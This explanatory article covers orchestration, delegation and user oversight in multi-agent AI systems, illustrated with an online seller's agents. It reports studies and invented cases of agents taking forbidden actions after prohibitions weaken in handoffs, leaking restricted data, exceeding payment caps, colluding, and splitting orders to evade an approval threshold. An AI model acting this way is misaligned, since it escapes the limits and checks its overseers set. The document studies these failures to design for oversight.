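# Orchestration, Delegation and User Oversight in Multi-Agent AI Systems

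## What single-agent and multi-agent AI systems are

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. In a single-agent system, one agent does all the reasoning. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that work on the same job and exchange messages or share files and data.

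A group of agents needs orchestration, which means that someone or something has to decide which agent does what, in what order and with what information, and how to combine the results. Delegation means giving an agent a task, the authority to carry it out and a duty to answer for it. Either the user or another agent can delegate. User oversight is the user's ability to understand, approve, redirect, stop and review what the agents do.

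### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It can write "your refund is on its way", but it can't issue the refund. To do that, it needs a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software makes available to it, such as a web search, a database query or a command that pays a customer back. The developer gives the model the function's name, a description and the form its inputs must take. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only outputs a structured request, while ordinary code runs the operation and the result goes back into the conversation.

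In each pass through the loop, the software sends the model its instructions, the list of tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a tool request, such as looking up order 4417. The software queries the shop's database, adds the answer to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, refuses to go on or reaches a length limit. Developers often set a maximum number of passes as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the same loop, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

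In an agent, unlike other software built on language models, the model picks the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, contrasts agents with "workflows", where code written in advance fixes the path. A program that always drafts an advertisement and then translates it is a workflow, even though it calls a model twice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes much the same distinction. It excludes simple chatbots and programs that label text as positive or negative, because the model does not control what happens next. The industry uses the word more loosely, and some of Anthropic's own customers call fixed workflows "agents" too.

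### Context and its limit

An agent's context is the input available to it when it chooses its next action. The only other information it can use is what the model learned in training. The context includes the instructions, every message and tool result, images, documents, tool descriptions, and the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before an answer.

The context has a maximum size in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit as one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models, and 200,000 for older ones. A million tokens is enough for several long novels, but an agent can still fill it because every pass through the loop adds a request and a result, and a single result may be a long document. When the context is nearly full, the software can delete old tool results or replace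 the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. The agent then continues with less detail about its earlier steps.

As the text in the context window grows, the model becomes less accurate and recalls less of it, even before the window is full. Anthropic and others call this context rot. It gives developers a practical reason to add a second agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends one when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again. The second agent reads this material in its own context and returns a summary.

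### One reasoning loop or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one with a "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that all perception, planning and action take place in one sequential loop controlled by one language model. A multi-agent system has several agents, each running its own loop with a language model, that communicate through messages, shared memory or an orchestration procedure.

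A system with one agent remains a single-agent system when that agent gets more tools. OpenAI knows of systems in which one agent manages more than fifteen distinct tools, and every result still goes into the same context, which the agent uses in the same loop to choose its next step. Self-critique does not add an agent either. A developer can instruct an agent to check its draft for mistakes, which may well improve the draft, but the criticism goes into the context that already holds the draft and the reasoning behind it. Kim and colleagues therefore treat self-reflection as part of a single decision-making process. A reviewer that starts from its own context and decides for itself what to check is a second agent, even if the same model powers both, because any number of separate loops can use the same model.

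A system is harder to classify when one agent uses another as a tool. In what OpenAI calls the manager pattern, a central agent uses tool calls to send requests to specialist agents and get results back, just as it would with a database. But a database runs fixed code, while a specialist runs its own loop and takes actions that the central agent may never see. A system with such a specialist is therefore a multi-agent system, even if the specialist is called like any other tool. A tool that makes a single call to a language model, for instance to sort an email into a category, is not an agent because it doesn't run a loop of its own.

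A subagent is an agent that receives its task from another agent. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own context, instructions, permissions and tools. An orchestrator is the agent or program that does the orchestration. Orchestrators are common but not necessary, since agents can also work as peers. Claude Code also has a mixed arrangement called agent teams, in which a lead assigns the tasks but the teammates also message one another. The user can talk to any of them directly.

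### An online seller with four specialist agents

*From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design of such groups with a person who sells goods on an online marketplace. A sales agent handles listings and enquiries. A pricing agent sets prices and haggles with buyers (Schömbs and colleagues sometimes give the haggling to a separate negotiation agent). A refunds agent handles complaints and returns, and a review agent answers customer reviews. A manager agent, the orchestrator, takes the seller's instructions and directs the other four.

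Suppose a buyer reports that a $40 lamp arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. The buyer has already left a one-star review.

If the seller has only one agent, its context starts with the shop's rules, the descriptions of its tools and the buyer's message. The agent looks up the order and finds that the lamp arrived six days ago. It opens the photograph, which shows the crack. It checks the shop's rules, which allow refunds for damaged goods within thirty days, and calls the refund tool. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by risk, taking into account whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake. A refund tool would rate high enough that the software might pause here for a further check. The payment system confirms the transfer. The agent then writes to the buyer, posts a polite reply under the review and stops. A single context now contains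 the complaint and every step the agent took, in order.

In the multi-agent system, the buyer's message goes to the orchestrator, which has no refund tool. It writes a task for the refunds agent, saying that the buyer of order 4417 reports a cracked lamp and attached a photograph, and asking the agent to decide under the shop's rules and report back. The refunds agent starts with a fresh context that contains its own instructions, its own tools and this task. It looks up the order, opens the photograph, pays the $40 and reports in one line that it confirmed the damage and refunded the buyer. The orchestrator reads that line but has not seen the order record, and it has not seen the crack unless it opened the photograph itself.

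Meanwhile the orchestrator has asked the sales agent whether other lamps from the same delivery are faulty, and has asked the review agent to answer the one-star review. The review agent can write "we have refunded you" only if it is told about the refund at the right moment. The pricing agent has nothing to do. If the buyer had offered to keep the lamp for half the price, the orchestrator would have had to decide whether to treat the offer as a refund or a pricing matter, which isn't necessary when one agent handles both. At the end the orchestrator collects the reports and sends the buyer a single answer.

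The buyer may not notice any difference, but the single agent used one loop and one context, while the group used four loops and four contexts, each containing part of the information.

### A formal description

Kim and colleagues represent an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). The four parts are easiest to understand through the example of the seller's shop.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
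| A | The set of agents, a₁ to aₙ, with n at least 1 | The orchestrator and four specialists, so n = 5 |
| E | The environment that all the agents share, act on and receive results from | The marketplace, order records, stock list and payment system |
| C | The communication topology: which agents can exchange messages | A link between the orchestrator and each specialist |
| Ω | The orchestration policy: how to combine the agents' outputs, whether the orchestrator may overrule a subagent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop | The rules by which the orchestrator merges the reports and closes the case |

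When n = 1, the system is a single-agent system. C then has no pair of agents to connect, and Ω determines little beyond when to stop.

Each agent has four parts of its own: a reasoning policy Φ, which is usually a language model; a set of possible actions, all of them tool calls; an internal memory M; and a decision function π, which takes the agent's history and yields its next action. The loop then comes down to three short equations, here for one agent at step t:

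αₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(αₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The agent chooses an action α based on its history h. The environment returns an observation o. The software appends the pair to the history (⊕ stands for appending), and the next step begins. The initial history h₀ contains only the task. For the refunds agent, h₀ is the orchestrator's short instruction, α₀ is the order lookup and o₀ is the order record. If the history exceeds the context limit, which is the maximum number of tokens, the software shortens it.

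In the full notation, each agent has its own history, and these equations don't copy anything from one agent's history into another's. Only messages do that, and Kim and colleagues place them outside the loop, in what they call the orchestration layer. But all the agents share one environment, so one can affect another without sending a message. For example, the sales agent can change a stock record just before the refunds agent reads it.

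Kim and colleagues built this description for a controlled comparison of one single-agent design with four multi-agent ones, for which a fixed set of agents is enough. In products, the set can change. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lets it vary with time because an orchestrator can create and dismiss subagents during a run. Schömbs and colleagues imagine this happening in the shop, where the sales agent sets up an extra agent for market analysis and the seller may not know that it exists.

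### Where such systems run in 2026

Programming is the most visible use of multi-agent systems. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command centre for software agents that work in parallel, and Claude Code has built-in subagents, including one that can search code but not change it. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the largest figures, saying that its Kimi Agent Swarm can run up to 300 subagents over 4,000 coordinated steps. Zhang, who collected these cases in May 2026, notes that nobody has independently reproduced Moonshot's figures.

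Web research is another established use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans an inquiry and creates subagents to search different parts of it at the same time. A separate agent then matches the statements in the finished report to their sources. Large companies commonly use multi-agent systems as assistants for employees. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates to specialist agents that consult company data, run code or carry out long jobs. The system is installed separately in several regions.

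Customer service, as in the lamp example, was already a typical job for single agents in 2024, and that included handling refunds. The multi-agent version is now a standard example. The sample code in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* has a triage agent that passes customers to a billing agent or a refund agent. Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the products, so it is better evidence of how they build these systems than of how widely customers use them.

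The term "multi-agent system" is older than language models. Researchers in distributed computing used it for programs that work together to gather information, and roboticists used it for swarms of simple machines. These earlier agents usually exchanged messages in a fixed format, as in "blackboard" systems, where programs post partial results to a shared store. The learning methods that grew out of this work assumed a fixed number of agents. Agents built on language models instead write to each other in ordinary prose, and an orchestrator can decide during the job how many to use.

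## Why a second agent creates new design requirements

A single agent working for an online seller could settle a customer's complaint about a cracked lamp with one context and one record of its steps. Adding a second agent changes five things. Each agent knows only part of the case, and their actions can conflict. Some agents receive the seller's instructions only through other agents. There may be no agent responsible for the whole result, and the seller may see only the orchestrator. Each change requires the designer to provide something more, although a single agent also needs some of the same things.

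### Split knowledge and colliding actions

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026) compares a group of agents to a network of computers, where each machine also depends on messages for information held by the others. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. An agent building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Sending both subagents the full request would reduce such misunderstandings, but their styles could still clash because neither can see the other's work. Someone has to decide what information each agent needs and settle shared choices in advance, which is a large part of orchestration.

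In 2025, Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers to use a single agent. By April 2026, Cognition was running groups of agents in its own products. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that these groups work best when only one agent makes changes and the others search, advise or review. Information split between agents still caused problems because manager agents acted as if their subagents had the same context, and Cognition had to correct this through training or instructions.

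Agents with clear and separate tasks can still spoil each other's work through shared data. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) records a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs many programs. A faulty update had left three programs on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected program, while Agent B had to prepare a test copy of one of them, which would later receive a little real traffic. After A listed the programs that needed repair, B copied its program, which was still on the bad version. A then repaired the three programs on its list, but not the copy. Both agents reported success, and the bad copy stayed in place. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

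The two agents never changed the same program, so giving each its own files would not have helped. On ten tasks chosen for this kind of overlap, agents without coordination succeeded in 13% of trials. The designer needs rules about the order of the agents' actions. Agents can take turns, which gives up the time saved by working in parallel, or the software can warn an agent when another has changed something it read. Lyu and colleagues built a system that gives such warnings. It came within 5% of the correctness of taking turns and ran 1.4 times as fast.

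### Intent, responsibility and the user's view

A subagent often works from another agent's version of the user's request and never reads the original. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a prohibition when one agent passes it to another. In one example, a company may not share a document until its security team approves, and the approval is missing. A reviewing agent notices this, but the note for the next agent mentions the approval only as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent sends the document.

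The reviewer correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. When the next agent received the original statement of the obstacle, it never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, the prohibition lost its force in 97.2% of handoffs, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the prohibition and had the receiving agent treat them as authoritative, so these are not everyday failure rates. In a further test, they added four items to weakened handoffs: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

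*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) connects such failures with an idea from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without question. An agent with a wide zone passes on a slightly wrong instruction as long as nothing in it looks dangerous, and so does the next agent. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because they prove only who sent a message and that nobody altered it, and here an honest agent wrote the wrong message. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) therefore proposes signing each of the user's requirements separately and checking the final decision against them.

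The user's permissions can also get lost. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows in which one agent passed questions to a specialist with access to confidential records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a person who had no right to it. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. When the software sent the person's permissions along with the task, there were no leaks in 20 new runs. A delegated task therefore has to come with the user's constraints and the limits of the agent's authority.

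In another of their simulations, five service agents dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could grant compensation up to its own limit, and the company capped the total. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents together exceeded the cap. They could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when under pressure to perform. A finance agent reviewed only requests above the individual limits. The designer has to make a person or agent answerable for the combined result and give them a record that links the total to the separate payments.

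In many designs, as Schömbs and colleagues point out, the user can talk only to the orchestrator. If a subagent fails and the orchestrator leaves this out of its report, the user may never notice. Instructions may also fail to reach a subagent in time. For example, a seller may tell the orchestrator to lower a discount limit when the pricing agent is already making offers under the old one. User oversight therefore requires a way to see the subagents' work directly and a stop command that reaches every agent.

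### Ten handoffs

A simple calculation shows why long delegation chains cause concern. Suppose that each handoff keeps the user's intent intact with probability p, that the handoffs are independent of one another, and that nobody repairs a loss later. The probability that the intent survives k handoffs is then

P = pᵏ

With p = 0.95 and k = 10, this gives 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the intent is lost in about four chains out of ten. Raising the result to 0.95 would require each handoff to succeed about 99.5% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula with a 3% loss per handoff and finds that 14.1% of the intent is lost after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. Both loss rates are illustrative assumptions.

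If each of ten handoffs succeeds 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole chain can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the failures are correlated. Agents that all run on the same model may misread the same phrase, which concentrates failures in a few chains and leaves more chains with none. In the extreme case, each chain fails at every handoff or at none, and 95% of chains succeed. At the opposite extreme, no chain fails more than once, so the ten failure rates of 5% add up and only 50% of chains succeed.

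The formula also assumes that later steps never correct an error. In a third simulation by Ma and colleagues, agents passed on information about a discount requested by a customer. A manager personally favoured the discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. Some runs ended with an email telling the customer that it was approved. But in 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared in a handoff, the workflow caught it before it reached the customer. If the chain of ten handoffs caught its losses at that rate, the intent would survive about 85% of the time instead of 60%.

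A single p also does not describe every kind of information. In their first summaries of the deal, the agents misstated how firmly a point had been established in 137 of 146 cases, but never misstated its scope. The figure of 0.60 applies to a chain in which every handoff is equally risky and nobody checks anything against the original request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one agent in a chain check against an independent source. It also recommends permission attenuation, which limits the harm a misinformed agent can do but does not make the agent better informed.

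### What single agents need too

Mieczkowski and colleagues list conflicts over shared data, communication overhead and delays caused by slow agents as problems that a single agent does not have. That claim is right about some of these problems but too strong for others.

Orchestration between agents requires at least two of them. A single agent plans its own steps, but it doesn't have to assign them to other agents, decide what to tell those agents or reconcile their reports. It also has no other agent to bargain with. Schömbs and colleagues contrast this with a sales agent that tries to cut a price for a quick sale and a pricing agent that refuses.

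A single agent also needs a record of its work, but that record is one sequence of steps, and anyone who reads it from the start can follow how the result came about. With several agents, the record branches at each delegation, and the branches overlap in time. In the cluster case, neither agent's log contains a mistake, and the problem appears only when someone lines up the two logs and sees that B read the version before A repaired it. A multi-agent trace therefore needs a common clock and a link from each task to the agent that assigned it.

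Oversight is necessary whether a system has one agent or two. A single agent that can issue refunds needs a spending limit, an approval step for risky payments and a way to stop it. Adding a second agent puts an intermediary between the user and some of the actions, so someone has to decide which approvals the intermediary may give.

There are good reasons to think that the difference between one agent and several is only one of degree. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, stress that single agents already make poor decisions, misuse tools and misread instructions, and that every group of agents inherits these risks. A single agent's edits can also conflict with those of a person working on the same file. If a single agent serves one customer in five separate sessions and never looks up the earlier payments, it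 can exceed the company's cap just as the five service agents did.

A single agent most resembles a group when it resumes from summaries of its own earlier work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions in which a summary had replaced the earlier conversation. About 81% of the users' instructions survived the next summary. The summaries lost only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. The agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

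The losses also build up. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth almost two, because each summary drew on the one before. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. *Governance Decay* (2026) also attributes the loss of safety rules to the summaries rather than to the model's inattention to long texts. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) includes memory and delegation among the places where a rule can stop being effective. The memory risk also applies to a single agent.

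A second agent changes the risk of losing intent only in degree, because a single agent already hands off work to itself when it writes a summary. Adding subagents may even replace some of the loss from summaries with loss from delegation, since their fresh contexts let the main agent summarize less often. Salle and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. But simultaneous work, bargaining and the choice of who does what all require at least two agent loops.

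### Agents as tools and models in several roles

A programming agent often calls a subagent that can search code but not change it. Yan writes that such read-only helpers "mostly resemble tool calls rather than true multi-agent collaboration". Tomašev and colleagues similarly reserve "delegation" for tasks more complex than those of an ordinary subroutine. Few of the new requirements apply strongly to this search agent. It needs a clear question, and the main agent needs to know where the answer came from, in case the search missed a file or read an outdated one. The refunds agent in the shop may receive its task through the same kind of call, but it judges a complaint and moves money. It therefore also needs limits on its authority, someone to answer for its decisions and a way for the seller to step in.

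The opposite case looks like a group but has only one loop. A developer can have a model act as planner, programmer and reviewer in turn, all in the same conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares this with a workflow of separate agents that run on the same model. It argues that both versions will produce any given transcript with the same probability if the model receives the same role instructions and visible history at each step. The proof also assumes that a tool always has the same effect for the same input, that the next role depends only on the visible history and tool results, and that both versions use the same random choices or none. In tests on seven benchmarks, the single agent performed about as well as the same-model workflows. It also cost less because the model could reuse its processing of earlier text.

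Giving one agent several job titles therefore creates no new requirements. This no longer holds once the contexts differ, which developers sometimes want. Cognition has a separate agent review the code that Devin writes. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe, and that it works best when it has not seen Devin's context. Without that context, the reviewer can more easily question decisions that Devin took for granted. But it also doesn't know what the user asked for, so Devin has to sort its comments and reject those that go against the user's instructions.

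### Failures specific to groups of agents

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute study "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls how all the agents are set up and used. Even in these systems, they write, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They describe six types of failure and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Failure type | How it arises | Invented case |
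|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on another agent's error without questioning it | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials, staff and trucks to match |
| Communication failures | Agents understand a message differently | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a public relations agent announces that power is back |
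| Monoculture collapse | Agents on the same model share its blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | A panel adopts the first agent's one-sided marketing plan |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | One agent stocks up for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% |
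| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that compete | One agent splits its orders into amounts of $9,999 to avoid another's approval threshold of $10,000 |

Reid and colleagues also mark which types matter in which kinds of system. A single agent is exposed to only one type, cascading reliability failures, because it can build on its own earlier mistakes. A system with an orchestrator and specialists is exposed to all six, and exposure rises further in groups without central control. The classification supports the claim that most of these failures require a group of agents. Reid and colleagues provide methods for analysing the risks but leave designers to establish how likely the failures are in each system.

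*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses a stricter criterion, excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. It sorts the remaining risks into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether they should cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as sellers' pricing agents in a market might.

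Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. Agents may hold private information or be unable to make promises that others trust. A small change in the connections between agents can alter the whole group's behaviour, and agents that keep adapting to one another can set off feedback loops. Competition and training may favour undesirable behaviour. A group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has, and having multiple agents gives attackers new ways to compromise the system. Hammond and colleagues also warn of "accountability diffusion", where it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for harm.

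They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models communicate better, but think conflict and collusion may get worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interests. This matters most outside the governed systems that Reid and colleagues analyse.

### When two users' agents meet

Suppose the seller's pricing agent haggles with a buyer's agent. Each has its own context, they exchange messages, and both act on the same marketplace. But they have no common orchestrator, and their users want different prices. The seller can stop only the pricing agent and has no right to read the full trace of the buyer's agent, which might reveal the highest price the buyer would pay. The negotiation can fail even if both agents serve their users perfectly.

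Agents trained differently can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had them try to make way for emergency vehicles. One moved right and the other left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is weak by today's standards, but greater ability alone would not remove the problem, because each copy followed its own rule correctly.

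A manager could give both agents the same rule if they belonged to one company, but a rule for agents acting for strangers has to come from an agreed protocol, a marketplace operator or the law.

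## Ways to divide work among agents and combine the results

Someone who controls all the agents on a job can choose how to divide the work, which agents may talk to each other and how to combine the results. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four ways of organizing multiple agents, or topologies: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. To see how they differ, suppose that lamp returns at the online shop have doubled and the seller wants to know why. The refunds agent can read the complaints, the review agent can read the customer reviews, the sales agent can check the stock and delivery records, and the pricing agent can check the discount history.

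### Four topologies

In the independent topology, each agent gets its task at the start and works alone. Either the seller or prewritten code divides the work, and the division stays fixed during the run. At the end, a program or model called an aggregator combines the agents' findings. Kim and colleagues' aggregator only joins the texts end to end, without comparing them or taking a vote, so that any gain would come from parallel work alone. A mistake by one agent therefore goes straight into the result. Two agents may also unknowingly do the same work, and if the sales agent finds the cause in its first minute, the others keep working.

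In the centralized topology, an orchestrator writes the tasks, reads the reports and decides what to do in the next round. The specialists talk only to the orchestrator. If the sales agent reports a bad delivery, the orchestrator can ask the refunds agent whether the complaints match it, and it can reject a finding that conflicts with the rest. But every report passes through one context, so if the orchestrator misreads a report, all four specialists may spend the next round on the wrong question.

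A decentralized group has no orchestrator, and every agent can message every other. All four receive the seller's question. Each proposes an answer, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds of debate. The result is the answer they agree on or vote for. Three other agents can object to a wrong answer, but the agents may also persuade one another to accept a mistake, or never agree. The designer has to limit the number of rounds and provide a rule for ties.

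The hybrid topology keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between specialists, as in Claude Code's agent teams. The refunds agent can ask the sales agent for a delivery date, while the orchestrator still assigns the tasks and writes the final answer. But two specialists can settle something between them without the orchestrator knowing. Kim and colleagues report that misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar errors occur at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid groups and 1.8% in centralized ones. In a guide, Microsoft advises developers to send all messages through the orchestrator. If two agents depend closely on each other, it suggests combining them into one composite agent that the orchestrator treats as a unit.

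### Calls and links

Kim and colleagues give formulas for the number of language model calls, leaving out constant factors. Here n is the number of agents, k the maximum number of steps per agent, r the number of orchestration rounds, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds in which specialists talk directly. The third column below shows the resulting number of calls for four agents with ten steps each and three rounds, with the constant factors set to one. The last column shows the average number of turns in the experiments.

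| Topology | Calls | 4 agents, 10 steps, 3 rounds | Measured turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | k | 10 | 7.2 |
| Independent | nk + 1 | 41 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | dnk + 1 | 121 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | rnk + r | 123 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid, one peer round | rnk + r + p, or (r + p)nk | 124 or 160 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues give two formulas for the hybrid topology. One counts a peer round as a single extra call. The other gives a higher figure because it counts a peer round as another full round of work by all four agents, and it fits the measured turns better.

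Many of these calls can run at the same time. In the centralized case, the four specialists work in parallel for ten steps, and then the orchestrator makes one call. Three such rounds take about as long as 33 calls in a row, although the seller pays for 123.

The measured differences are smaller than the calculated ones because every design had the same total budget, which left each agent in a group with fewer steps. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages in which the number of turns grows in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. Going from four agents to eight would triple the turns. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a group exceeds three or four.

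The number of links also depends on the topology. An orchestrator with 12 workers forms a star with 12 links. If the workers all talk to each other instead, n workers need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 66 for 12 workers. A thirteenth worker adds one link to the star but 12 to the full network.

If each of the twelve workers sends a 2,000-token report in each of three rounds, the orchestrator in the star reads 72,000 tokens of reports. In the full network, each worker reads 66,000 tokens from the other eleven, for a total of 792,000. The star uses far fewer tokens but puts almost all of the reading into a single context.

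### Five patterns in current use

Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* describes five patterns, which developers can combine. Microsoft calls the manager-led pattern "magentic". Its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, has offered stable versions of all five patterns in Python and .NET since July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

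| Pattern | Who chooses the next agent | How the results come together | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Code, in a fixed order | Each agent works on the previous agent's output | The work may have to return to an earlier stage |
| Concurrent | Code or a model starts several at once | An aggregator combines them, or each result stands alone | Agents change the same data, or no rule exists for contradictory results |
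| Group chat | A chat manager | The agents write in one shared conversation | Nobody can tell objectively when the task is complete |
| Handoff | The agent now in charge | The last agent in the chain gives the answer | Several parts of the work could run at once |
| Manager-led | A manager agent that keeps revising a plan | The manager combines them | The work is urgent or the solution is already known |

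The guide illustrates the sequential pattern with a law firm. One agent chooses a contract template, a second adapts the clauses, a third checks them against regulations and a fourth assesses the risk. If the first agent picks the wrong template, the other three will work on the wrong contract unless something stops them.

Group chat lies between the centralized and decentralized topologies, since the agents read each other's messages but a manager decides who may reply. The agents usually discuss a matter without changing any running system. In a common version called the maker-checker loop, one agent makes a proposal and another criticizes it until it passes. Microsoft suggests at most three agents, because endless discussions become harder to prevent as the group grows. A person can take over as the manager.

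As an example of the handoff pattern, suppose the buyer of the cracked $40 lamp offers to keep it for half the price. The refunds agent checks the photograph and confirms the damage, but it has no authority over prices. It transfers the conversation to the pricing agent, which takes full control and accepts the offer. The pricing agent has no refund tool, so it hands the case back to the refunds agent, which pays $20 and closes it. Only one agent works at a time. If each agent treated half-price offers as the other's job, they could pass the buyer back and forth indefinitely. Having a person take over after a set number of transfers would prevent that.

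In the manager-led pattern, the seller might ask a manager agent to find out why lamps arrive broken and fix the problem. The manager writes a plan, which Microsoft calls a task ledger. The refunds agent reports nine complaints, and the sales agent finds that seven of the nine lamps came from one delivery. The manager adds a step to return the rest of that delivery to the supplier. But the other two lamps came from older stock, so the manager asks the refunds agent to look at the photographs again. The photographs of all nine lamps show boxes without padding. The manager deletes the return step, which a sequence written in advance might well have carried out. It then proposes better packaging, which the seller has to approve.

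### The contract net and the blackboard

Researchers in distributed computing developed two other ways to divide work long before language models. The computer scientist R. G. Smith published the contract net in 1980. In this scheme, a manager announces a task, the conditions for taking part and a deadline for bids. Agents able to do the task reply with bids, which might include how soon they could finish. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back. The winner can also split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

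When a manager asks twelve workers to bid on a task, the process can take 26 messages: twelve announcements, twelve bids, an award and a report. Direct assignment takes two. Bidding is worth the extra messages when the manager can't see how busy the workers are or what data they hold. With language models, however, a bid is partly a prediction of the model's own performance, and an overconfident agent may win tasks it can't do. The manager can reduce this risk by weighing each agent's past results as well as its bid.

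In a blackboard system, agents search a shared store of partial results, called the blackboard, for work they can take further. Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system from the 1970s, had separate programs for sounds, words and phrases. When a program could build on a guess already on the blackboard, it posted a new one. The programs never had to communicate directly, and developers could add a new program without changing the rest.

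Kim and colleagues note that the fixed message format of blackboards limits how directly agents that write prose can use them, but parts of current systems resemble blackboards. In a group chat, all the agents write to one shared thread, and a task ledger lists the work that remains open. Developers can restore some of the old structure by requiring separate fields for each entry's claim, source and status. A shared store also spreads errors, because every agent that reads a wrong entry may build on it.

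### What an orchestrator decides

Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent gets a task, what the agents tell each other, how to combine their results and when to stop.

A subagent is useful when part of the job can go ahead without waiting for the rest. In a Minecraft test by Kim and colleagues, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralized group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. A financial question was better suited to division, because one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or examined operations.

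*SwarmBench* (2026) describes a new subagent by four settings: its role, its model, its tools and its local context, which includes the task. For the broken lamps, the orchestrator could create a photograph inspector. The inspector would need a model that reads images, a tool for opening order photographs and a list of nine order numbers, but not a refund tool.

The evidence on which agent should get the strongest model is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' web research test, centralized groups with strong subagents and a weaker orchestrator did better than groups with a strong orchestrator and weaker subagents in all three model families. But *SwarmResearch* (2026) reports that Minimax-M2.5, the model its subagents used, struggled as an orchestrator even when it only had to choose which earlier solution to develop further. The experimenters used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for that role. The two tasks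 differed, so a designer would need to test both arrangements on the task the system will perform.

The orchestrator also has to decide how much of the history to pass on. Microsoft's guide lists the full record, a summary, or only a new instruction as options, and recommends the last if the agent can do its task without the history. The orchestrator should pass on any prohibition from the user in its original wording, because summaries tend to weaken it. Facts that change during the job, such as the current price of the lamp, belong in one shared record that agents consult when needed, because copies in separate messages may soon be out of date.

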